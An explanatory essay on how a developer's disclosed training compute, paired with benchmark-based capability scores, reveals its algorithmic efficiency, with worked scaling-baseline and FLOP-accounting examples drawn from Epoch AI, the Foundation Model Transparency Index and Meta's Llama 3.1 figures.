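# What Disclosed Training Compute and Measured Capability Reveal About an AI Developer's Algorithmic Efficiency

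## Training compute, measured capability and why developers guard efficiency

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The usual unit is the FLOP (floating point operation), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, and the largest training runs take more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. Researchers use the total to compare models and track the industry's growth, and regulators use it to decide which models need closer attention.

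Most leading developers do not disclose the total compute used to train their models, and some give competition as the reason. The total alone does not reveal a model's design, training data or techniques, and an engineer at a rival company could not build anything from it. Together with the model's measured capability, it forms a compute-capability pair. An outsider can judge how efficient the developer's methods are by comparing this pair with the capability other developers have obtained from similar amounts of compute.

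### What the two numbers measure

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. It reads text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a word. During pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token throughout an enormous body of text, and the training software adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. Each token requires arithmetic with every active parameter, meaning every parameter the model uses for that token. In some designs, only a small share of the parameters are active for any one token. Doubling either the number of tokens or the number of active parameters therefore roughly doubles the compute a run needs, measured in FLOP.

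Developers then put the model through further stages, together called post-training. One is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of answer more likely. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it answers. More compute in initial training still helps. Computing power used for answering doesn't count as training compute, so it can raise a model's test results without increasing the training total.

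The total depends partly on which stages of development are counted. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual scoring of how much AI developers disclose, breaks down the estimated $10 million cost of IBM's Granite 3 8B model. IBM spent $4 million on data processing, $2 million on trial runs to choose the training settings, $2 million on the final pretraining run, and $2 million on post-training and its experiments. A figure for the final pretraining run alone would cover only a fifth of that spending.

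Capability is harder to put into one number. Developers and outside testers test models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring method. A capability score combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

### Scaling laws and the compute multiplier

A scaling law is a regular relation between the resources used to train a model and the model's performance. Dario Amodei, who helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI before co-founding the AI developer Anthropic, described the idea at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025. He said that AI systems using fairly simple algorithms get better at cognitive tasks across the board when they are trained with more computation and data. His group measured the trend when a model cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and forecast that it would continue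 at costs of $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion.

A model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, is much easier to forecast than its particular abilities. In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that researchers can sometimes predict loss to several significant figures. But a model may start doing arithmetic quite abruptly, although the probability it gives to the right answer may have climbed from one in a million to one in a thousand well before that. Amodei also said that nobody has a satisfying explanation of why scaling works so smoothly. A scaling baseline, the fitted relation between compute and capability for a reference set of models, therefore summarizes past results, with no theory to guarantee that the next result will fit.

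A made-up baseline shows how the comparison works. Suppose that a reference model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scores 50, and that every tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points. Then

S = 50 + 10 × log₁₀(C / 10²⁴)

where S is the capability score and C the training compute in FLOP. On a chart with a logarithmic compute axis this is a straight line, which passes through 60 at 10²⁵ FLOP and 70 at 10²⁶. Each further 10 points costs ten times as much compute as the last.

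Suppose a developer finds a better training method and reaches a score of 60 with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half of what the baseline requires. This is a compute multiplier of 2, usually written 2x. If a method with multiplier m works equally well at every scale, the score becomes 50 + 10 × log₁₀(m × C / 10²⁴). A 2x multiplier therefore raises the whole line by about 3 points, since 10 × log₁₀ 2 is roughly 3. People in the industry call this shifting the curve. When improvements don't interfere with each other, their multipliers multiply, so a 2x method and a 1.5x method together give 3x.

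Algorithmic efficiency is the same comparison for a whole model. It is the compute the baseline would need to reach the model's capability, divided by the compute the model used, which in the example is 10²⁵ / (5 × 10²⁴) = 2. The ratio reflects every difference between the developer and the reference set, including better data, and does not show which of them produced the gain.

In this example, an outsider who knows only that the model scores 60 cannot tell whether its developer used 10²⁵ FLOP with ordinary methods, 5 × 10²⁴ with methods twice as efficient, or 10²⁴ with methods ten times as efficient. Knowing the training compute as well would let them work out which, to the extent that the baseline is right.

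Real curves are not always parallel. Amodei told Patel that older designs such as recurrent neural networks, which handle distant context poorly, would have followed a curve with a different slope. When slopes differ, the multiplier between two designs changes with scale, so a single figure such as 2x holds only near the amount of compute at which it was measured.

### Why efficiency is worth guarding

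At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei estimated that the cost of producing a given level of model intelligence was falling by roughly 4x a year, mainly through better algorithms, while spending on models was rising by something like 10x a year. These are round numbers from a talk, given without supporting data. If the 4x figure is right, the cost halves every six months, so a company with a 2x efficiency multiplier that nobody else has is about half a year ahead of the field in efficiency.

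A developer with more efficient algorithms can save money or train a better model for the same money. Amodei argued that more chips produce a better model however efficient training has become. An efficiency improvement therefore makes the compute a developer already has more valuable, and it does the same for anyone who copies it.

In the same talk he spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He said that China is known for large-scale industrial espionage, that people were surely trying to steal such secrets and might be succeeding, and that American companies needed more help from their government. He gave no example and was arguing for government help, so the remark is better evidence of how a developer sees its methods than of what any one of them is worth. The figure is still plausible. If a training run costs $1 billion, a method that cuts the compute by a tenth,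 an efficiency multiplier of only 1.11, saves $100 million.

In the 2023 interview, Patel asked how Anthropic had kept its model's architecture from leaking, and Amodei described a need-to-know rule. Anthropic calls innovations that make training more efficient "compute multipliers", because they are equivalent to having more compute, and it tells people about a given multiplier only if they need to know. Very few people could leak all of the secrets, though more could leak one. Amodei compared the arrangement to the compartments of intelligence agencies and said that Anthropic had introduced it over the previous few months. Some of the secrets are short enough to leak easily. Amodei said these are like "a one line equation", while others are more complicated. He was sure that a company of a thousand people in which everyone knew everything would have both a leaker and a spy.

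Together with a capability score, a compute total would reveal roughly the product of all the multipliers, but none of those equations. A rival would see, for example, that a developer is three times as efficient as the baseline, but not that the 3x combines a 2x and a 1.5x gain, or where either came from.

Google has come closest to stating this worry in public. It told Wan and colleagues that specific numbers of FLOP, along with parameters, "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach". It also warned that combining these figures with the model's architecture and a summary of its training data would help outsiders work out more, creating a risk to security as well as trade secrets. Google does not mention benchmark scores. It gives no example of a competitor gaining from a FLOP figure, so its statement leaves open how well founded the concern is.

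### The retreat from disclosure

OpenAI set the pattern for leading models in March 2023, when its technical report on GPT-4 presented benchmark results at length but withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and training method. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons. That October, Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani observed in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) that companies in the field were becoming less transparent, and named OpenAI as an example.

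The Index scores each developer on 100 indicators, giving one point for each kind of information the company adequately discloses. The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, when several companies disclosed their FLOP totals and hardware for the first time. It fell to 40.69 in 2025.

Part of that fall comes from changes in the test. Wan and colleagues kept only 9 indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and made several stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, and all four did badly. Comparing only the nine companies that appear in both years is fairer, though they too faced the new indicators. Seven of them scored lower, while IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, scored higher. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency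 Index* (2025).

Training compute is among the most opaque areas. The 2025 Index gives it nine indicators:

- compute used in the final training run
- compute used in all, including research and experiments
- duration of the final run
- type and amount of hardware
- provider of the computing
- energy used
- carbon emitted
- water used
- division of compute among the company's teams

The average company met 26% of them, and the spread is very wide.

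| Share of compute indicators met | Developers |
|---|---|
| 100% | IBM, Writer |
| 44% | DeepSeek |
| 22% | AI21 Labs, Meta |
| 11% | Alibaba, Amazon, Google, xAI |
| 0% | Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI |

The four companies at 11% each earned their one point by naming themselves as the provider. Only IBM and Writer stated the compute used in the final run. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, disclosed the hardware and duration, from which outsiders can calculate a rough total. Wan and colleagues add that the developers of the models thought to have used the most compute disclose the least.

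Cases where a developer stopped disclosing something are stronger evidence of a retreat from disclosure than the averages, because they do not depend on how the Index sets its questions. AI21 Labs reported a training total of 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 but gave no total in 2025. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025.

Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, reviewed the succession of leading models and found that, as of December 2026, no developer had reported the training compute for any of them. The research group Epoch AI estimates training compute from outside, but its figures can be off by as much as a factor of 30, and almost none of the past year's leading models has an estimate. An error that large would hide a 2x or even a 10x difference in efficiency, so a developer's own figure would be much more useful to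 a rival than the existing estimates. The companies have these figures because they need them for regulatory reporting.

Ritchie wants these figures published so that the public can tell how much of AI progress comes from more compute and how much from better know-how. Compute can grow only as fast as chip factories, data centres and power grids are built, whereas know-how could advance much faster. To separate the two across the whole field, she relies on the same comparison that a rival would use to measure one company's lead.

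There has been some movement toward disclosure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. This allocation is different from the amount of compute used to train a particular model.

Disclosure of capability has not declined in the same way. Twelve of the thirteen companies in the 2025 Index, all except Midjourney, publish evaluations of what their models can do. Wan and colleagues attribute this to commercial incentives, since good results help sell the product. Only AI21 Labs and IBM release the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests, and no company adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the test questions. But outsiders do not have to rely on published results, because anyone with access to a model can run benchmarks on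 it. A developer can delay this by keeping a model in-house, in which case neither its capability nor its training compute is public. Once the model is on sale, customers and competitors can measure its capability, but the developer can still withhold its training compute.

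## How a compute figure and a benchmark score yield an efficiency estimate

If a developer disclosed a model's training compute, an outsider could turn the figure into an efficiency estimate in five steps:

1. Collect the model's scores on many benchmarks.
2. Reduce them to a single capability score.
3. Fit a scaling baseline to other models whose compute and capability are both known.
4. Read off the compute that the baseline needs to reach the model's capability score.
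5. Divide that amount by the compute the developer disclosed.

The last two steps are simple arithmetic. Most of the difficulty is in step 3, where the outsider has to estimate how much extra compute raises capability when nothing else changes.

The division makes sense only if differences in efficiency explain why developers get different results from the same compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) provides evidence for this from about 100 public models. A few underlying capabilities accounted for the models' performance, and model families differed only in how efficiently they converted training compute into those capabilities.

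*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) works through the whole procedure using public data. Three of its five authors work at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which funded the study.

### From many benchmarks to one capability score

A single benchmark can serve as the measure of capability, but only over a narrow range. Epoch AI found that most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP score little or no better than random guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Above that level, accuracy rises by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute. A model 6 points above this trend would look about three times as efficient as usual, because a 6-point gain normally takes √10, or about 3.2, times as much compute. As scores approach 100%, the benchmark stops distinguishing good models from better ones.

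Ho and colleagues join many benchmarks into one scale. They give each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and suppose that

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability here, not its compute as in the made-up baseline earlier, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), is an S-shaped curve that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With α = 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. With a larger α, scores climb from near 0% to near 100% over a narrower range of capability. Test designers use a similar equation to compare students who sat different exams.

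The data consist of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The gaps are tolerable as long as enough models link the benchmarks together, so Ho and colleagues dropped every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They then estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once with a least-squares fit, which takes a few seconds and minimizes the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores.

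The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same amount to every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed one benchmark, a common-sense reasoning test called WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. On this scale, the original GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4.5 is at 2.09, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting is at 2.65. The best models have gained about 0.55 units a year.

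This fit does not use training compute or release dates. If the capability score were partly based on compute, comparing the two would prove little. A single number doesn't show how models specialize, but it predicts individual results fairly well, accounting for 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

Epoch AI maintains a public version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. As described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index keeps the same equation but gives each model a range of plausible values as well as a central one. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Slopes can differ greatly even between benchmarks of equal difficulty. For example, a model needs about 35 index points to climb from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore places a model more precisely if the model is near its level, while WeirdML is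 informative over a wider range.

The index covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives September 2026 figures of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A rival can look up the capability figure in the compute-capability pair.

### Fitting the baseline

The baseline relates capability to compute:

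C = k ln F + b

F is training compute in FLOP and ln is the natural logarithm. The return to compute, k, is the capability a model gains each time its compute grows by a factor of e, about 2.72. Algorithmic quality, b, covers everything else that affects capability, so if two models are trained with equal compute, the more capable one has the higher b. Ho and colleagues assume that better algorithms and data raise b but do not change k, so progress raises the line of capability against ln F without changing its slope.

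Fitting a single straight line to every model's capability against the logarithm of its compute overestimates k, because developers have been adding compute and improving their methods at the same time. Suppose that k is 0.168, and that a developer's new model uses ten times the compute of its old one and has a b that is 0.20 higher. The extra compute adds 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units of capability, and the better methods add 0.20. A line through the two models has a slope of about 0.25, which is about 50% steeper than the true slope. Because both models lie on this line, it also shows no gain in efficiency.

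Ho and colleagues avoid this by estimating k within families of models that share the same algorithms and data. Within a family, b is constant, so differences in capability come from compute. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta, with four models in each. The three estimates of k average 0.168, so doubling the compute adds about 0.12 units of capability.

With k set to 0.168, they calculated b for the other models as C − k ln F. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year. Other choices of k give very different rates.

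| Models used to estimate k | k | Yearly fall in compute needed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5x (2x to 10x) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4x (1x to 10x) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20x (7x to 50x) |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 6x |
| All models with compute estimates | 0.22 | 2.7x (1.1x to 6.5x) |

Across the three families, the estimates range from 1x (no progress) to 50x, with the highest from Llama 3.1. If extra compute adds little capability, better methods must explain more of the progress. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 slope than of the others, but they found no strong reason to exclude it. The last row, which ignores families, has the largest k and the slowest progress, as expected from the example above.

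Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, objects that this k rests on only 12 models. By admitting distilled models, which learn partly from another model's output, Ho and colleagues could add a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with a k of 0.15. The average barely moved, to 0.1625. This is mildly reassuring about the average, but it doesn't help much with a developer that publishes nothing about its own scaling, since an outsider cannot tell which family's slope it resembles.

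Scher's alternative does not use k. It tracks the least compute anyone has used to reach a given capability and measures how fast that amount falls. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median result was 16x a year and a weighted average was about 60x. But the rates for different capability levels ranged from 2x to 30,000x, so scarce data is a problem for this method too. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho weighed the various estimates and settled on about 10x a year, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x.

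Ho also concedes there that an earlier paper assumed that all labs had equally good software at any given time. This is clearly false, and correcting for it might cut the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine. Compute figures from more developers would let researchers estimate each lab's b separately.

A rival that trains its own models can measure the return to compute directly by training a family of models on one recipe, instead of relying on a slope estimated from Llama. The developer InfiX AI ran controlled experiments like this for *InfiX-V1* (2026), using training loss as the measure of performance. It trained two kinds of models on the same data: fixed models, which had their full size from the start, and grown models, which began with fewer layers and gained more partway through. InfiX fitted loss as a × P^(−0.0597), where P is training compute in petaFLOP/s-days (units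 of about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP) and a was 2.426 for the fixed models and 2.394 for the grown ones. The grown models therefore need (2.394 / 2.426)^(1/0.0597), or 0.80, of the compute to reach the same loss, which is a compute multiplier of 1.25 for one technique with everything else held constant.

The result also depends on which models the baseline represents. A line through typical models shows how far a developer is ahead of typical practice. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses about 7,000 model versions and six benchmarks to estimate the upper edge, the score that only the best models reach at each level of pretraining compute. Few models would have an efficiency above 1 against this edge, and the ratio would show how close a developer comes to best practice.

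Comparing a new model with older ones makes its methods look better than they are. If the compute needed to reach a given score falls 6x a year, a model with average methods looks six times as efficient when the reference models are a year older. The size of this effect may vary by subject. Zhang and colleagues estimated the best scores attainable at each level of compute from earlier models, then checked the estimates against later ones. The estimates held up well on four of the six benchmarks, but in mathematics the best attainable scores kept rising.

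### Dividing by the disclosed figure

Let b₀ be the algorithmic quality of the reference models. Solving the baseline for compute gives the amount they would need to reach capability C, and dividing by the disclosed compute F gives the developer's algorithmic efficiency, E:

E = exp((C − b₀) / k) / F

Suppose a reference model and a rival developer's model each used 10²⁵ FLOP and scored 2.00 and 2.30, respectively. At k = 0.168, the reference methods would need exp(0.30 / 0.168), or about 6, times as much compute to reach 2.30, which is 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The rival developer used 10²⁵, so its algorithmic efficiency is about 6. With k at 0.20 the estimate would be 4.5, and with k at 0.12 it would be 12.

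| Gap in capability at equal compute | k = 0.20 | k = 0.168 | k = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.6x | 1.8x | 2.3x |
| 0.30 | 4.5x | 6x | 12x |
| 0.60 | 20x | 36x | 148x |

Uncertainty about k matters more as the gap widens. The three answers are close enough to be useful when the gap is 0.10 units, but they differ by a factor of seven when it is 0.60.

The gaps between today's leading models are small. GPT-6 Astra scores two points higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Judging by the two models that anchor the index, one point is very roughly 0.04 units on the older scale. If both models had used equal compute, the two-point gap would imply that OpenAI's methods are about 1.6 times as efficient as Anthropic's, assuming a k of 0.168 still applies.

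Two developers rarely use the same amount of compute. The general comparison is

E₁ / E₂ = (F₂ / F₁) × exp((C₁ − C₂) / k)

The reference quality b₀ has dropped out. If the two capability scores are equal, k drops out too, and the efficiency ratio is just the ratio of the two compute figures. A company whose own model performs about as well as the disclosed one therefore hardly needs a baseline. Ho and colleagues mention that GPT-5 performed similarly to xAI's Grok 4 but used around a fifth of the training compute. Based on these outside estimates of compute, OpenAI's methods were about five times as efficient as xAI's.

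Small errors in the capability score also have large effects on the efficiency estimate. Ho and colleagues checked whether models do better on benchmarks that leading developers report than on ones they don't, which would suggest training to the test. Measured capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. That difference was not statistically significant, but at k = 0.168 it corresponds to a factor of 2 in efficiency. The choice of benchmarks could therefore create an apparent efficiency advantage large enough to matter.

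InfiX published a similar comparison to promote its own model. *InfiX-V1* plots benchmark scores against pretraining compute and defines "intelligence per compute" as a measure of how efficiently a recipe converts compute into capability. By this measure, the company's base model scored roughly 8x as high as the next best model in the comparison, which included models from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The 8x covers everything InfiX did differently, including several rounds of growth and a changing mix of training data.

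### Running the equation backwards

Any two of capability, compute and efficiency determine the third. For most leading models, outsiders know only the capability, but they can estimate the compute by assuming an efficiency.

Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate undisclosed training compute when it compiled a list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. For each of several benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA, it fitted an S-shaped curve relating score to training compute, using models whose compute was known. It then found the compute on each curve that matched the score of the model with undisclosed compute, and took the median of these estimates. The choice of reference models builds in an assumption about efficiency. Epoch AI used only models at least as compute-efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, because it thought the models with undisclosed compute were probably more efficient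 than Llama 3.

The method gave estimates of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o, 3.6 × 10²⁵ for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.6 × 10²⁵ for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Epoch AI did not use it for reasoning models such as o1, because they work through a problem at length before answering and that extra compute raises their scores. It also left out Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the others, because progress in algorithms would have made the estimate too high.

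To test the method, Epoch AI held out models with known compute and estimated that compute from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0.

| Held-out model | True compute (FLOP) | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Estimated ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
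| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |

The last column is the error for someone trying to guess the compute, but a rival who knows the true figure can read it as the efficiency estimate. The estimated compute is what the baseline needs to reach that level of performance, and step 5 of the procedure divides it by the true compute. On this reading, DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times as efficient as the reference models.

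Some of the variation in that column is noise. Epoch AI also ran the same test with the whole Llama 3 family held out at once, which gives an idea of how much. The three Llama 3 models were trained in mostly the same way, so their ratios should be nearly equal, but they were 0.5, 3.2 and 1.2. An estimate from one compute figure and one benchmark score can evidently be off by a factor of two or three. DeepSeek-V2's ratio is higher than any of these, but not by enough to rule out chance.

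A rival learns nothing about a developer's efficiency by putting an estimate of this sort back into the formula. The figure of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, was estimated from the model's scores as the compute the baseline would need to reach them. The formula therefore gives an efficiency of exactly 1, however good Anthropic's methods were. For the same reason, the guidelines in Epoch AI's *Estimation* exclude such figures from any analysis of how benchmark performance depends on compute.

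A disclosed total replaces the assumption with a measurement. The efficiency estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have been 3 if Anthropic had reported 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 0.5 if it had reported 7.2 × 10²⁵. Even an imprecise remark helps, provided that it is independent of the benchmarks. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI used this to estimate its compute at between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which leaves the efficiency uncertain by a factor of about nine.

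### What a second disclosure adds

One compute-capability pair shows how efficient a developer was when it trained that model. A second pair from the same developer shows how fast it is improving. If the models came out t years apart, the yearly gain in efficiency is

r = [(F₁ / F₂) × exp((C₂ − C₁) / k)]^(1/t)

where 1 marks the older model and 2 the newer. The level of the baseline no longer matters. Neither does any distortion that affects both models equally, such as a habit of leaving certain stages of training out of the total.

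Suppose a developer reports 10²⁵ FLOP for a model that scores 2.0 and, a year later, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for one that scores 2.5. At k = 0.168, the older methods would have needed about 20 times the original compute to reach 2.5. The developer used only twice as much, so its efficiency rose 9.8x in a year. The gain would be 6.1x if k were 0.20 and 32x if k were 0.12, but the estimate for the whole field would also change, to 4x at 0.20 and 20x at 0.12. The developer is improving faster than the field in every case, so a rival could be fairly confident of that without knowing the right k.

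One real pair of models gives an estimate without k. Scher compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came out about seven and a half months later. By Scher's calculation, the newer model took 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, about a tenth as much as the older one, and it scored higher. Alibaba's efficiency had therefore risen by at least 10x, which is 40x a year. Part of the newer model's advantage came from reasoning at length before it answered. But the two base models, which lacked that training, were very close in capability, so most of the tenfold gain remains in this fairer comparison.

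When two models are released less than a year apart, converting the ratio between them to a yearly rate magnifies any error in the ratio, and shorter intervals magnify it more. If the ratio is off by a factor of 2.2, the yearly rate is off by the same factor for models a year apart, and by a factor of 4.8 for models six months apart. Ho and colleagues give the extreme example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4. Treating the 5x difference between them as a month of progress would imply a rate of 5¹² a year, or more than 200 million. But the two models came from different companies, so the difference doesn't measure how fast either company was improving.

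Two disclosures from the same generation would tell a rival something else. If a developer trains a small and a large model with one recipe and reports the compute for both, then b is the same for each, and the return to compute follows directly:

k = (C₂ − C₁) / ln(F₂ / F₁)

For example, if ten times the compute raises the score by 0.46, k is 0.20. The rival could then use the developer's own slope instead of an average over Llama models. This fails if the small model was trained on the large one's output, since the two would no longer share a recipe.

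## What token counts, run duration and chip-hours add

Developers sometimes publish other facts about a training run, such as how many tokens the model read, how many chips the run used or how long it took. None of these measures efficiency by itself, but each is a term in one of two equations for training compute. A rival who knows some of the terms can solve for the rest:

F ≈ 6 × N × T

F = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

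F is training compute in FLOP. The first equation holds for a standard transformer, the design behind most large language models. N is the number of active parameters and T is the number of training tokens. The second equation gives the number of operations the hardware performed. Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform per second, and utilization is the share of that speed the run achieved. Developers often multiply the number of chips by the hours they ran and report the result as chip-hours.

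| Known together | What a rival can calculate |
|---|---|
| Compute and tokens | Active parameters |
| Compute and active parameters | Tokens |
| Tokens and active parameters | Compute |
| Compute, chip-hours and type of chip | Utilization |
| Number of chips, type of chip and run duration | Compute, given a guess at utilization |
| Tokens, active parameters, chip-hours and type of chip | Compute and utilization |

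### Where the 6 comes from

To process a token, a model multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. A model that is answering users does little more than this. Training also needs a backward pass, which passes the model's error back through the network to work out how to adjust the parameters. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* shows that the backward pass takes two more matrix multiplications of the same size at each layer. One finds how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and the other carries the error back to the previous layer. Each takes two operations per parameter, so the backward pass takes four and training takes six in total. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) used the same figure to estimate the compute of its experiments.

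The factor of 6 leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others in the same text. Attention takes a larger share of the compute as texts get longer. How To Scale Your Model gives the ratio of attention compute to all other compute as the length of the text in tokens divided by eight times the model's width, the number of values that represent each token. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, has a width of 16,384, so attention adds about 6% to the compute for texts of 8,192 tokens and 100% for texts of 131,072 tokens.

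Developers can save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them during the backward pass. A run that repeats the whole forward pass this way performs eight operations per parameter per token. Its total measured on the hardware could then be a third higher than the total calculated from the model's size and token count.

### Compute and tokens give the size of the model

Suppose a developer discloses that it trained a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 20 trillion tokens. Dividing the compute by six times the tokens gives 500 billion active parameters. Generating a token takes two operations per active parameter, or about 10¹² FLOP.

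From there a rival can estimate what the model costs to run. An H100, the Nvidia chip that Meta used for Llama 3.1, performs up to 989 trillion operations per second in the usual 16-bit number format, according to NVIDIA. At 20% utilization, one chip would produce about 200 tokens per second. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, a million tokens cost about $2.80. The rival can compare this with the developer's list price to roughly estimate the developer's profit margin, or how far the developer could cut prices.

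This is only a guide, because serving costs also depend on memory. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many alternative blocks, but the chips must hold all of them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.8 billion total parameters and 5.1 billion active parameters for the larger model. The compute equation can reveal only the active count.

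### Compute and chip-hours give utilization

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B to check both equations. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta pretrained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The first equation gives

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which is the total Meta reports. In its model card, Meta puts the training time at 30.84 million H100-hours. Running at peak speed for that long, the chips would have performed

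(3.084 × 10⁷) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) = 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Dividing the first figure by the second gives an average utilization of about 35%.

Meta reports higher figures: 43% when training on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384 chips, and 38% on 16,384 chips with very long texts. Those figures cover only the time when training was running, while the chip-hours presumably also include downtime. In one 54-day period, Meta counted 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected and most of those due to hardware faults. A single failed chip could force the whole job to restart. Even so, Meta spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training. Taking 90% of 41% gives 37%, which explains most of the gap.

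Attention can account for the rest. NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10¹⁶ operations for training Llama 3.1 405B on one sequence of 8,192 tokens, about 9% more than the factor of 6 gives. Adding 9% to the compute raises the average utilization from 35% to 38%. If Meta's measurements include attention, 41% utilization for 92% of the time would also average 38%. The match may be partly luck, since Meta's hours could include some post-training, which the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations exclude.

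The same calculation gives oddly low utilization for the smaller models in the family. Meta reports 7.0 million H100-hours for the 70B model and 1.46 million for the 8B, with at least 15 trillion training tokens each, which implies average utilization of about 25% and 14%. Attention takes a larger share of the work in smaller models, but not by enough to explain the gap. Either Meta ran these models much less efficiently, or the reported chip-hours include work beyond pretraining on those tokens. A rival who treated the 14% as a measure of Meta's engineering could therefore be badly wrong.

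Utilization is a different kind of trade secret from algorithmic efficiency. It depends on how well engineers divide the model among thousands of chips, keep data moving between them and recover from failures. Raising utilization from 20% to 40% halves the chip-hours a run needs, but the FLOP total and the finished model stay the same, so algorithmic efficiency does not change. If a developer at 20% learns that a competitor reaches 40% on the same chips, it knows it has room to improve but does not learn how.

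Chip-hours without a FLOP total combine algorithmic efficiency with how efficiently the chips were used. Willison's *DeepSeek_V3.pdf* compares DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million chip-hours with Llama 3.1 405B's 30.84 million. That elevenfold gap could in principle have come from better algorithms, better use of the chips or both.

OpenAI reports 2.1 million H100-hours and 5.1 billion active parameters for gpt-oss-120b, but says only that the training data contained "trillions of tokens". At Llama 3.1 405B's average utilization of 35%, those chip-hours would have been enough for about 85 trillion tokens, several times what Meta used for that model. At 10%, they would have been enough for 24 trillion. So OpenAI may have used an enormous amount of text, trained on the same text many times, run its chips at low utilization, or included reinforcement learning in the hours. If OpenAI had given an exact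 token count, a rival could have calculated the average utilization, though the result would be uncertain because the hours may include reinforcement learning.

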